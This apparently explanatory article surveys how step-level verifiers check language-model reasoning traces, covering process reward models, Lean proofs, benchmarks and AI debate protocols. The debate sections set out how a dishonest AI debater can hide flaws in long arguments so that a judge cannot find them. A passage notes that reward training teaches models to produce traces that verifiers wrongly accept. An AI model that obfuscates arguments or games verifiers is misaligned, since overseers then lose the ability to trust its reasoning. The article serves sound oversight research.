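# When step-level checks catch errors in language-model reasoning, and when errors with a shared cause pass them

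## Reasoning traces, verifiers and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. When it works on a problem in mathematics, science or programming, it usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps tend to improve the answers, and they also give people and other programs something to check. Many systems now check the steps one at a time, as the model writes them or afterwards, and act on the verdicts. Such checks catch some mistakes with little computation but miss others. Which mistakes they miss depends on what the check examines and whether the cause of the mistake also affects the checker.

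### Traces and steps

A trace is the sequence of steps a model writes to get from a problem to an answer. How a trace is divided into steps affects what a verdict means. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted every line of a solution as a step, including the last, which states the answer. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, split solutions at blank lines, some broke into short fragments and others into long paragraphs containing several inferences. They then had a language model redo the breaks so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning.

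A small invented problem gives a trace to work with. A jacket costs $120 after a 20% discount. What do three such jackets cost at the original price, with 10% tax? A model writes:

1. 120 × 1.2 = 144
2. 144 × 3 = 432
3. 432 × 1.1 = 475.20

All three equations are true, but the answer is wrong. A 20% discount leaves 80% of the original price, so the original price is $120 ÷ 0.8 = $150. Three jackets cost $450, or $495 with tax. The model treated a 20% increase as the reverse of a 20% discount. No line of the trace states that assumption, which shows only in the choice of 1.2 as the multiplier.

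### Judging a step, finding the first error, judging the answer

A verifier is any program, model or person that judges whether a step or an answer is correct. A local check tests one step, using at most the problem and the steps before it. A global check tests the whole solution or its answer.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the local check. The verifier receives the problem and the first *k* steps, and it returns "yes" if step *k* follows validly from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming the earlier steps are correct. Checking a whole trace means running the verifier on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The first "no" marks the first error. If an earlier step is wrong, the definition permits any verdict.

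It is hard to decide how to label a step that follows correctly from an earlier error. Suppose a solver finds x = 2 where the right value is 3, and then does flawless algebra with 2. Zheng and colleagues use this case to explain why their benchmark asks only for the earliest error, because the later steps are valid algebra but build on a wrong value. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. It also treats the verdict on each step, the location of the first error and the verdict on the whole response as separate tasks. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels the trace up to each point instead of labelling later steps on their own, so once the trace contains an error, every longer stretch counts as erroneous too. In the jacket trace, the first error is in step 1 under any of these conventions, but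 step 2 correctly multiplies a wrong price, and whether it counts as a second error depends on the convention.

Wrong steps can lead to a right final answer, so a verdict on the answer is not a verdict on the steps. Among solutions with correct final answers, the *ProcessBench* annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to the hardest olympiad set. A checker that only compares the final answer with a key would accept all of these flawed solutions.

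### Four kinds of verifier

Deterministic checkers are programs that apply fixed rules. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built one from a computer algebra system, which is software for manipulating and evaluating mathematical expressions. Their program scans a model's text for completed equations as the model writes. It skips definitions and equations that look like conditions to solve, then evaluates both sides of each remaining equation, substituting sample numbers for any variables. The result is "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and only "fails" triggers any action. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds of processor time. The program checks each equation without using the problem or the earlier steps, so it can find a wrong sign or a bad expansion but not a misreading of the problem.

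Unit tests are deterministic checkers for code that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones. They can pass a faulty program if no test triggers the fault. Proof assistants such as Lean check every inference in a formal proof. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that they certify only that the proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may not express the intended problem.

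A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a trace. It usually reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training one requires labelled steps. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on grade-school problems, but large-scale labelling began with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). This OpenAI team collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 harder problems and released them as PRM800K. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the training used labels only up to the first wrong step. The team chose wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. The resulting verifier chose better among candidate solutions than one trained on final answers alone. The models in that experiment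 are now outdated, but researchers still train on the dataset, although Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of its labels are faulty.

Human labels are expensive, and the substitutes change what the score means. One common method samples many continuations from a given step and records how often they end in the right answer. Jia and colleagues object that this score reflects the expected success of what follows the step rather than the correctness of the step itself. A wrong step could score well if the model often recovers from it. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses labels from the Lean proof assistant to train a verifier that takes ordinary mathematical prose as input.

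A third kind of verifier writes a critique before it gives a verdict. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call these verifiers generative, in contrast to models that output only a score. Some are general language models prompted to write critiques. Others are trained for the task, like the one that Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained on 1,000 machine-written critiques. In a sample critique, the verifier checks a solution that gives the surface area of a block after a small cube is cut from its corner. It recomputes the original area as 40, questions whether the cut leaves the area unchanged, works out that three faces disappear and three new ones appear, and accepts the step. Readers can follow the written reasons, but these are weaker evidence than they look, because Khalifa and colleagues kept training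 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels and did not grade the reasoning.

The simplest check is to prompt a model to review its own trace. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier findings that language-model judges favour text they wrote themselves and that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback. If the model wrote 120 × 1.2 because of an error in how it handles percentages, the same error may well affect its review.

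Practical systems mix these kinds. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses code to recompute the calculation steps and a language model to judge the assumptions and deductions. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) similarly uses a program to check format, arithmetic and physical units. The program can guarantee that the units in a step match, but not that the step is scientifically sound.

### False acceptance and true acceptance

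A verifier gives a wrong verdict when it accepts a wrong item or rejects a correct one. An item can be a step, a whole trace or an answer, depending on what the verifier judges.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Item is correct | True acceptance (rate τ) | False rejection (rate 1 − τ) |
| Item is wrong | False acceptance (rate α) | True rejection (rate 1 − α) |

The false acceptance rate α is the share of wrong items that the verifier accepts, and the true acceptance rate τ is the share of correct items that it accepts. Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect τ of 1 but also an α of 1. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker models in their tests marked nearly every step correct.

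Programs can also reject many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 language models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions, so α was at most about 21%. But they accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones.

Papers do not name the two kinds of error consistently. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong response that the verifier accepts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses it for the opposite, a correct step that the model flags as an error. Balcan and colleagues call accepting a wrong step a soundness error and rejecting a right one a completeness error. They argue that soundness errors usually do more harm, because the system then builds on the wrong step, whereas after a false rejection it can often try again.

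Using the wrong denominator can also distort an error rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports verdicts on 500 answers to competition problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. It rejected 0.028672, for example, although the answer key had the equal fraction 448/15625. A language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168. Those 168 are 33.6% of all answers, but α is the share of wrong answers that were accepted. Since the judge rejected 81 correct answers, at most 419 of the 500 were wrong, so its α was at least 168/419, or 40%.

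*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory, points out that when a verifier accepts a claim, it has only failed to refute the claim in the attempts it made, not certified it.

### Reach and coverage

Some errors never come before the check at all. Reach is the share of a task's errors that appear in a form the check can evaluate. Coverage is the share of the task's naturally occurring errors that the verifier catches:

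coverage = reach × catch rate within reach

If 60% of the errors on a task are false equations, and an equation checker flags 90% of those, its coverage is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Tested only on false equations, the checker has an α of 10%. For the task as a whole, its α is 46%, counting any step it cannot evaluate as accepted.

Elimelech and colleagues' algebra checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on which of three models wrote them. The checker was the same each time, so coverage depends on the model and the task as well as the checker. These figures only approximate coverage, because a flagged equation need not be the reason the answer was wrong. For one model, the checker flagged more than half of all answers while only 37.6% were wrong, so at least 15% of all answers were flagged but correct. In those cases, either the model wrote a false equation and recovered,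 or the checker rejected a claim that holds under the problem's own assumptions.

An arithmetic check passes all three steps of the jacket trace because the calculations are correct. The error is in the choice of calculation, which the check doesn't test, so a more precise calculator would pass the same steps. A critic that reads the problem along with the trace can check whether 120 × 1.2 gives the original price. It rejects step 1 if it handles percentages correctly, but if it has the same misconception as the solver, it passes all three steps and may add a fluent explanation of why adding 20% restores the price.

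Substituting the answer back into the problem exposes the error. Since 475.20 ÷ 1.1 = 432 and 432 ÷ 3 = 144, the trace implies an original price of $144. Taking 20% off gives 144 × 0.8 = 115.20, but the discounted price in the problem is $120. This global check applies the discount in the direction the problem states it, so it does not rely on the trace's faulty method for reversing a discount.

Checking an answer by substitution can also miss errors. For the equation x² = 4, the answer x = 2 passes, although the solver has missed the solution x = −2. *Grading the Graders* (2026) likewise distinguishes checks of correctness from checks of completeness. In one of its test episodes, a check of the final answer caught an altered range, [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1], that step-by-step checks could not detect.

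### What verdicts are used for

The simplest use of a verdict is to accept a trace or withhold its answer. A system can also intervene during the reasoning. The algebra checker of Elimelech and colleagues stops the model after a false equation, deletes everything after it, adds a note with the two unequal values and lets the model continue. Balcan and colleagues study systems that generate new steps until the verifier accepts one. A verifier can also choose among many solutions that a model has written to the same problem. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores of each solution and chose the one with the highest product. Developers also train models by rewarding traces that the verifier accepts, so the models also learn to produce traces that it wrongly accepts.

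## When correct steps guarantee a correct answer

A system that accepts a trace when every step passes its check relies on induction. The first step follows from the problem, the next follows from the problem and the first step, and so on to the answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines sound reasoning this way, counting a solution as correct if and only if each step follows logically from the problem and the preceding steps. Its formula scores each step 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, then multiplies the scores, so one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong.

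### Five premises

The induction guarantees a correct answer only if all of these hold:

1. The solver and the verifier read the problem correctly.
2. The verifier checked every claim that the answer depends on.
3. Each check asked whether the step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted.
4. Each verdict was right.
5. The steps together answer the question, with no case left out.

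Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. For example, the correct answer to "How many integers *n* satisfy *n*² ≤ 10?" is seven, counting the integers from −3 to 3. In each row of this table, one premise fails and leads to a different wrong answer.

| Premise that fails | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | Solver and verifier both take "integers" to mean positive integers. The trace lists 1, 2 and 3. | 3 |
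| Every claim checked | The verifier skips a sentence that wrongly limits *n* to values from −2 to 2. It checks the count that follows, which is correct. | 5 |
| Right question asked | The trace shows that *n* is at most 3 in size, then writes 2 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks the multiplication but not whether it counts the integers, and zero is missing. | 6 |
| Right verdicts | The trace claims that 4² = 8, so *n* runs from −4 to 4. The verifier wrongly accepts this. | 9 |
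| No case left out | The trace correctly shows that 0, 1, 2 and 3 work and that larger numbers do not, then stops. A program takes the four listed values as the answer. | 4 |

Like the arithmetic check in the jacket problem, the check of 2 × 3 = 6 fails because it confirms the multiplication without testing whether it was the right one to do.

The trace that leaves out the negative numbers contains no false step. If it had added "these are the only solutions", a local check could have rejected that claim. An omission is therefore a local error only when the trace includes a claim that it is complete. The definition in *Right Is Not Enough* also allows omissions, since a solution that makes three valid steps and stops halfway satisfies it.

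Developers sometimes drop a premise on purpose. Guo and colleagues left calculation errors out of the instructions for their own step verifier because a calculating program can often handle them. That is reasonable if the system calls such a program, but otherwise some claims go unchecked.

A correct answer also does not prove that the steps are correct, as the *ProcessBench* annotations showed. Graduate students working for Guo and colleagues judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of 117 solutions with correct answers, and in none of the 13 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The solutions came from two open-weight models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

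### Formal proofs and the translation of the problem

A proof assistant such as Lean comes closest to guaranteeing the premises, since it checks every inference. A missing piece of a proof shows up as the placeholder "sorry". Lean also rejects a proof that omits a case, provided the formal statement covers that case. But it cannot guarantee the first premise, because a person or a model has to translate the problem into the formal statement.

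Checking the inferences is valuable in itself. In July 2026, a mathematician asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to formalise their paper *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) in Lean. The model worked for eight days, and on the second day the formalisation exposed gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed in the arguments for two cases. The model then repaired the arguments.

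Translation errors can be common, though. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a self-published evaluation, tested Harmonic's Lean theorem prover, Aristotle, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a complete, machine-checked proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. So for at least 30.3% of the problems, or about 250, it gave a valid proof of a different theorem.

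Lean offers some protection when a mistranslated statement is false, because a false statement has no valid proof. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, describes three such statements. Each had passed several rounds of review by the AI agent working on it. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a human found counterexamples. The project recommends having a human review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and treating repeated failure as a sign that the statement may be wrong. There is no such warning when a mistranslated statement happens to be true, because its proof succeeds.

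Small choices can change what a statement means. *AIProver* (2026) instructs a language model to decide which kind of number the statement concerns, and not to weaken the conclusion or add assumptions that make the theorem trivial. The kind of number matters because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is therefore true for the natural numbers but false for the integers.

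Sometimes the problem is wrong before anyone translates it. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124, one of the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm the formal statement. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Aristotle had solved this weaker version.

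Erdős Problem 728 was vague in a different way. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Aristotle's first proof settled one reading of the question. Forum participants then identified another reading as the intended one, and Aristotle proved that version two days after the first proof was announced.

A formal proof can also differ from the informal argument it supposedly translates. In one example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used a different argument, so Lean confirmed the theorem but not the user's proof.

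Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, because that takes judgment. For a benchmark of open Erdős problems, the research organisation Epoch AI took most of its formal statements from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. It used software to write the statements for the other 17 problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom checked each one against the original. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses a language model for this kind of review. Each prompt covers one category of error, such as an ambiguous problem, and lets the model flag doubtful cases. The model can still miss translation errors, and Lean's guarantee does not cover them.

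### What the theory of step verifiers assumes

Most step verifiers are trained models without Lean's guarantees. Balcan and colleagues worked out what guarantees such a verifier could have if it learned from its mistakes. Their central assumption is that the problem and the preceding steps are enough to judge whether a step is correct. They also assume that an oracle, such as a human expert, supplies the true labels, and that at least one candidate verifier always agrees with it. The learner sees traces one at a time, which may be chosen to be difficult. It predicts the first wrong step in each, then finds out whether it was right. Predicting a step after the first error counts as a soundness mistake, and predicting one before it counts as a completeness mistake.

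A learner that is forbidden to make soundness mistakes, meaning it must never accept a wrong step, can make many more mistakes overall. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate verifiers and one is perfect. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with every mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step can accept only when all remaining candidates do. Each false rejection may eliminate just one candidate, so this learner can make as many as 1,023 mistakes, for example when each candidate rejects a different single trace and accepts all others. In that example, a learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept everything until it is wrong, and that mistake identifies the perfect verifier.

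Balcan and colleagues generalise this trade-off. For any set of candidates and any permitted number of soundness mistakes, they define a number called the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension. They prove that a learner can limit its total mistakes to that number, and that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

The result also applies to generating solutions. Suppose a model gets the next step right with probability at least *g* whenever the earlier steps are right. It may complete a correct trace of *L* steps with probability only *g*^*L*. With *g* = 0.5 and 20 steps, that is about one in a million. If a verifier checks each proposed step and the model tries again after a rejection, the number of attempts per step grows only in proportion to 1/*g*, times a logarithmic factor. The combined system returns either a trace or "I don't know". The theorem gives an upper bound on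 how often it returns a wrong trace, and the bound is zero if the verifier never makes soundness mistakes.

The verifier has to train on traces that its own verdicts helped produce. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which wrongly rejecting a good step puts the generator into a failure mode where it often proposes a particular bad step. A perfect verifier never triggers this failure mode, so a learner trained only on records of a perfect verifier can't learn which bad step to reject.

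These guarantees can fail in several ways. If no candidate agrees with the oracle on every step, the limits on mistakes do not apply. If the oracle consistently misjudges some kind of step, a successful learner will misjudge it too, since "correct" in the theorems means whatever the oracle accepts. And if the oracle judges only whether each step is valid, a perfect copy of it will accept a trace that leaves out a case. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not certify progress toward an answer. Their result about generation avoids this problem by assuming that the model can extend every correct partial trace it produces into a complete correct one. They note that this assumption suits an oracle that checks progress as well as logic.

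One of their examples, a river-crossing puzzle, shows when local checking is enough. A farmer must take several items across in a small boat, and some items cannot be left alone together. Each step of the trace gives the position of the farmer and every item. The verifier checks that each move is allowed and that the final step has everything on the far bank. Together, these checks ensure that the trace solves the puzzle, because whether a move is legal depends only on the positions before and after it. In a proof by cases, however, the final step is justified only if the earlier steps covered every case, so the verifier must check the latest inference and also look for cases the earlier steps missed.

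### How errors add up over a long trace

Even a low error rate matters over many steps. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being wrong if all the earlier steps are right. A 20-step trace is free of errors with probability 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so 18.2% of traces contain an error. Now suppose a verifier independently catches each error 80% of the time. Each step then has a 0.2% chance of containing an uncaught error, and the share of traces with at least one is

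1 − 0.998²⁰ = 3.9%

At 200 steps, 86.6% of traces contain an error and 33.0% contain an uncaught one.

The 18.2% figure requires only that each step has a 1% chance of error when all earlier steps are correct. The 3.9% figure also depends on the steps being independent, so that an error in one step does not change the chance of an error in another, and catching one error does not change the chance of catching the next.

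Dependence between steps can lower the 3.9% figure but can raise it only slightly. The average trace contains 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 uncaught errors, so at most 4% of traces can contain one, however the errors cluster. A more serious risk is that the checks catch fewer than 80% of this solver's errors, perhaps because that rate was measured on different errors.

The calculation also omits misreadings, because they don't accumulate step by step. Suppose the solver and verifier misread 5% of problems in the same way, on top of the errors above. Perfect checking of every step would still leave those 5% wrong. With the original error and catch rates, the share of traces with an undetected fault would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.961, or 8.7%.

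False rejections add up too. A verifier that accepts 99% of correct steps, with independent verdicts, rejects 18.2% of fully correct 20-step traces.

### Arguments whose faulty step nobody can find

This assumes that the verifier checks every step. For very long arguments, researchers have looked for ways to check only a few. In AI debate, two systems defend opposing answers and break their arguments into smaller claims, until a human judge can settle a single claim without reading the rest. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument.

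Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often failed when they tested it with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that the argument contained a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long but correct argument, so the judge could not tell the two situations apart.

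Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. A fast test shows that it has smaller factors, but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim into two parts, that there are no prime factors below some number X and that there are none above it. At least one part must be false, but a debater who could always identify a false part would be able to factor the number. Splitting the claims further leads to the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge could see that the fast test is much easier to check than the search for factors.

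Their physics debates were more worrying, because they found they could build such arguments for every question they were studying. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, then repeats this with another subclaim. After many rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has a stock of plausible false claims to build on. Honest arguments were also long. The team had written out less than half of two of them, and each already contained around 30 claims. The judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to favour the honest side.

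Barnes and Christiano conclude that spot checks justify trust in an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 20 at random finds it 2% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, then when it is wrong, the same 20 checks find a false step about 88% of the time.

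In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the honest opponent's task to estimating probabilities. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. The prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with larger rewards for larger errors in proportion to their size.

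The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth on average. This estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover, as long as each claim has few subclaims.

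An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument has stability factor *s* if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the main conclusion with probability at most *s* × ε. A smaller *s* means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so *s* = 4 however many studies there are.

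A chain of deductions is much less stable. If the conclusion needs all *q* subclaims to be true, small chances of error in each can add up, and *s* equals *q*. With *d* rounds, training needs on the order of *s*^*d* debates to produce a useful signal, compared with *q*^*d* in the older form of debate. With ten subclaims per claim and four rounds, that is roughly 81 debates if *s* = 3 and 10,000 if *s* = 10. The new protocol therefore needs about as many debates as the older form when every step of a proof must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

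Dishonest provers gain little even without stability, but an honest prover whose only argument is unstable also loses. The guarantees hold on average, not for every question. They also depend on a corrected definition of stability. Three of the coauthors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently, and the July 2026 version fixes the error.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the earlier version of the protocol. Commenting on it, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but thought it did not solve her original examples. In her view, the difficulty had always been to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile, and rejecting everything that might be obfuscated does not achieve this. In the same discussion, Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, added that the estimator must know what the prover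 knows, because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator could not resist.

There is little practical evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, but the training did not produce truthful reasoning. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the training method can learn. However, both players started from a one-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether capable models would do better.

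### Proofs that a few spot checks can test

Mathematicians can make spot checks reliable, but they have to rewrite the proof first. In an ordinary proof, a false step may affect only one line, and a reader who skips that line misses the error. A probabilistically checkable proof encodes the whole argument with so much redundancy that any error shows up in many places.

For example, a simple code replaces a three-bit message, such as 101, with a table of eight entries, one for each possible group of positions, including the empty group. Each entry records whether the number of ones in its group is odd or even. Changing one bit of the message changes four of the eight entries, because half of the groups include that position. The encodings of any two different messages of the same length differ in exactly half of their entries, so checking one entry at random reveals the difference half the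 time. A complete proof system also needs tests that the table is a genuine encoding and that the encoded message is a valid proof. The table doubles in length with every added bit, so practical constructions need more compact codes.

In the early 1990s, complexity theorists proved that any formal proof a computer can check efficiently can be rewritten, without becoming unmanageably longer, so that a verifier needs to read only a small number of randomly chosen bits. That number stays the same however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correctly encoded valid proof. If the statement is false, it rejects any supposed proof with probability at least one half. Ten independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in 1,000.

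Reasoning traces in ordinary language have no such encoding. The theorem applies only to formal statements, so it does not help detect a mistranslated problem, and the prover needs a complete formal proof before it can encode one. In his discussion with Barnes, Irving mentions a related algebraic encoding that could give any claim plenty of independent evidence, and so make the argument for it stable. But the subclaims would then be about the encoded problem, and a model that knows the original answer may not know whether they are true. The protocol therefore also requires that an honest prover can answer every subclaim it puts forward.

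## Which errors step-level verifiers catch in practice

For reasoning in ordinary language, only testing can show what share of errors a verifier catches. That share varies widely with the kind of error, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that wrote the trace.

### ProcessBench and its F1 score

Researchers often test step-level verifiers on *ProcessBench*, the source of the annotations described earlier. Its problems come from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the verifier either identifies the first wrong step or marks every step as correct.

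Two rates go into the score. Let *e* be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and let *c* be the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

F1 = 2*ec* / (*e* + *c*)

The lower of the two rates has more influence on F1. A verifier that accepts every solution has *c* = 100% and *e* = 0, so its F1 is 0, although the ordinary average would be 50%. A verifier gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it identifies the wrong step, so *e* can be well below the share of flawed solutions it rejects.

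Step-level verifiers score lower on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found the first error in 70.0% of flawed grade-school solutions but only 45.2% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The share of flawless solutions it accepted also fell, from 91.2% to 65.6%, and its F1 fell from 79.2 to 53.5.

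### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce count only 10.3% of the problems in *ProcessBench* as open-ended. The rest have a short final answer, which a verifier may have memorized in training. In *Hard2Verify*, which the team released in October 2025, 78.5% of the samples are open-ended, so the verifier has to check the argument.

The team took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote step-by-step solutions without web search or code. The team discarded unsuitable responses, such as those with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, labelled every step with access to the official solutions. Reviewers then checked the labels three times. The work took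 more than 500 hours.

The benchmark's strict rule counts a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake, and the annotators also rejected steps that relied on a claim the solution had not properly justified. By this standard, 780 steps, or 42%, were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The rule for dependent steps gives early mistakes extra weight. A verifier that catches one and rejects everything built on it gets credit for every dependent step, but it can lose credit for all of them if it misses the mistake.

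Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on the benchmark's three tasks. A solution fails if the verifier rejects any step. Each score in the table is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong ones.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
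| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Verifiers score highest when judging whole solutions because a verifier that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason is still right that the solution is flawed.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored a state-of-the-art 78.3 on *ProcessBench*, but it scored 37.3 at finding the first error on the new benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The new benchmark has harder problems, stronger solvers and stricter grading, so we can't tell from these drops which change matters most. Pandit and colleagues describe scores under 50 as worse than random guessing, but 50 is too high a baseline for the first-error task. The solutions average about nine steps, so a verifier that picked a step at random would find the first error about one time in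 nine.

The weaker verifiers scored low because they accepted many wrong steps. The published arithmetic and harmonic means are enough to work out how often each verifier accepted correct steps (τ) and wrong steps (α). Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4 both accepted about 98% of correct steps, but Llama accepted about 90% of wrong ones and Claude accepted 56%.

A verifier's instructions also affect its accuracy. Some verifiers found the first error more reliably when they labelled every step and the researchers took the first rejection as the answer. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but it lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. More reasoning before the verdict also helped. The score of gpt-oss-120B on judging every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6 when its reasoning effort was set to high instead of low.

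When the three solvers checked their own solutions, they usually agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than they had solved correctly. A verifier that accepts every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the share that is correct. The result therefore shows only that the models usually did better than that baseline, though Pandit and colleagues take it as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving.

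### Newer models

These verifiers all date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models locate errors much better. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) tested five models on 100 synthetic logic traces of 7 to 10 steps with planted errors. GPT-4o found the first invalid step in 16.0% of traces, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Google's Gemini-3.1 in 82.5%. Kimi-K2.5, also a recent model, found it in only 10.3%.

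Gemini-3.1 judged 94.1% of individual steps correctly but was less accurate at finding the first error. Chi and Wang conclude from this gap that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. A simpler explanation is that to find the first error, a verifier has to judge that step and every step before it correctly. If the error is in step 5 and the verdicts are independent, 94.1% accuracy per step would find the first error 0.941⁵, or about 74%, of the time, which is less than Gemini-3.1 achieved.

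Short logic exercises with planted errors are much easier to follow than olympiad proofs, so this result does not predict how Gemini-3.1 would score on *Hard2Verify*. It does suggest the 2025 scores understate what the best verifiers can now do. But solvers have also improved, which changes the errors verifiers need to catch.

### Contradictions, inventions and omissions

Verifiers catch some kinds of error far more reliably than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this outside mathematics, with traces that explain a moral judgment about a picture and a short description. They started from sound explanations and made one of three small edits:

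- Omission: they removed a sentence that the judgment depended on.
- Contradiction: they rewrote a sentence to deny its original claim.
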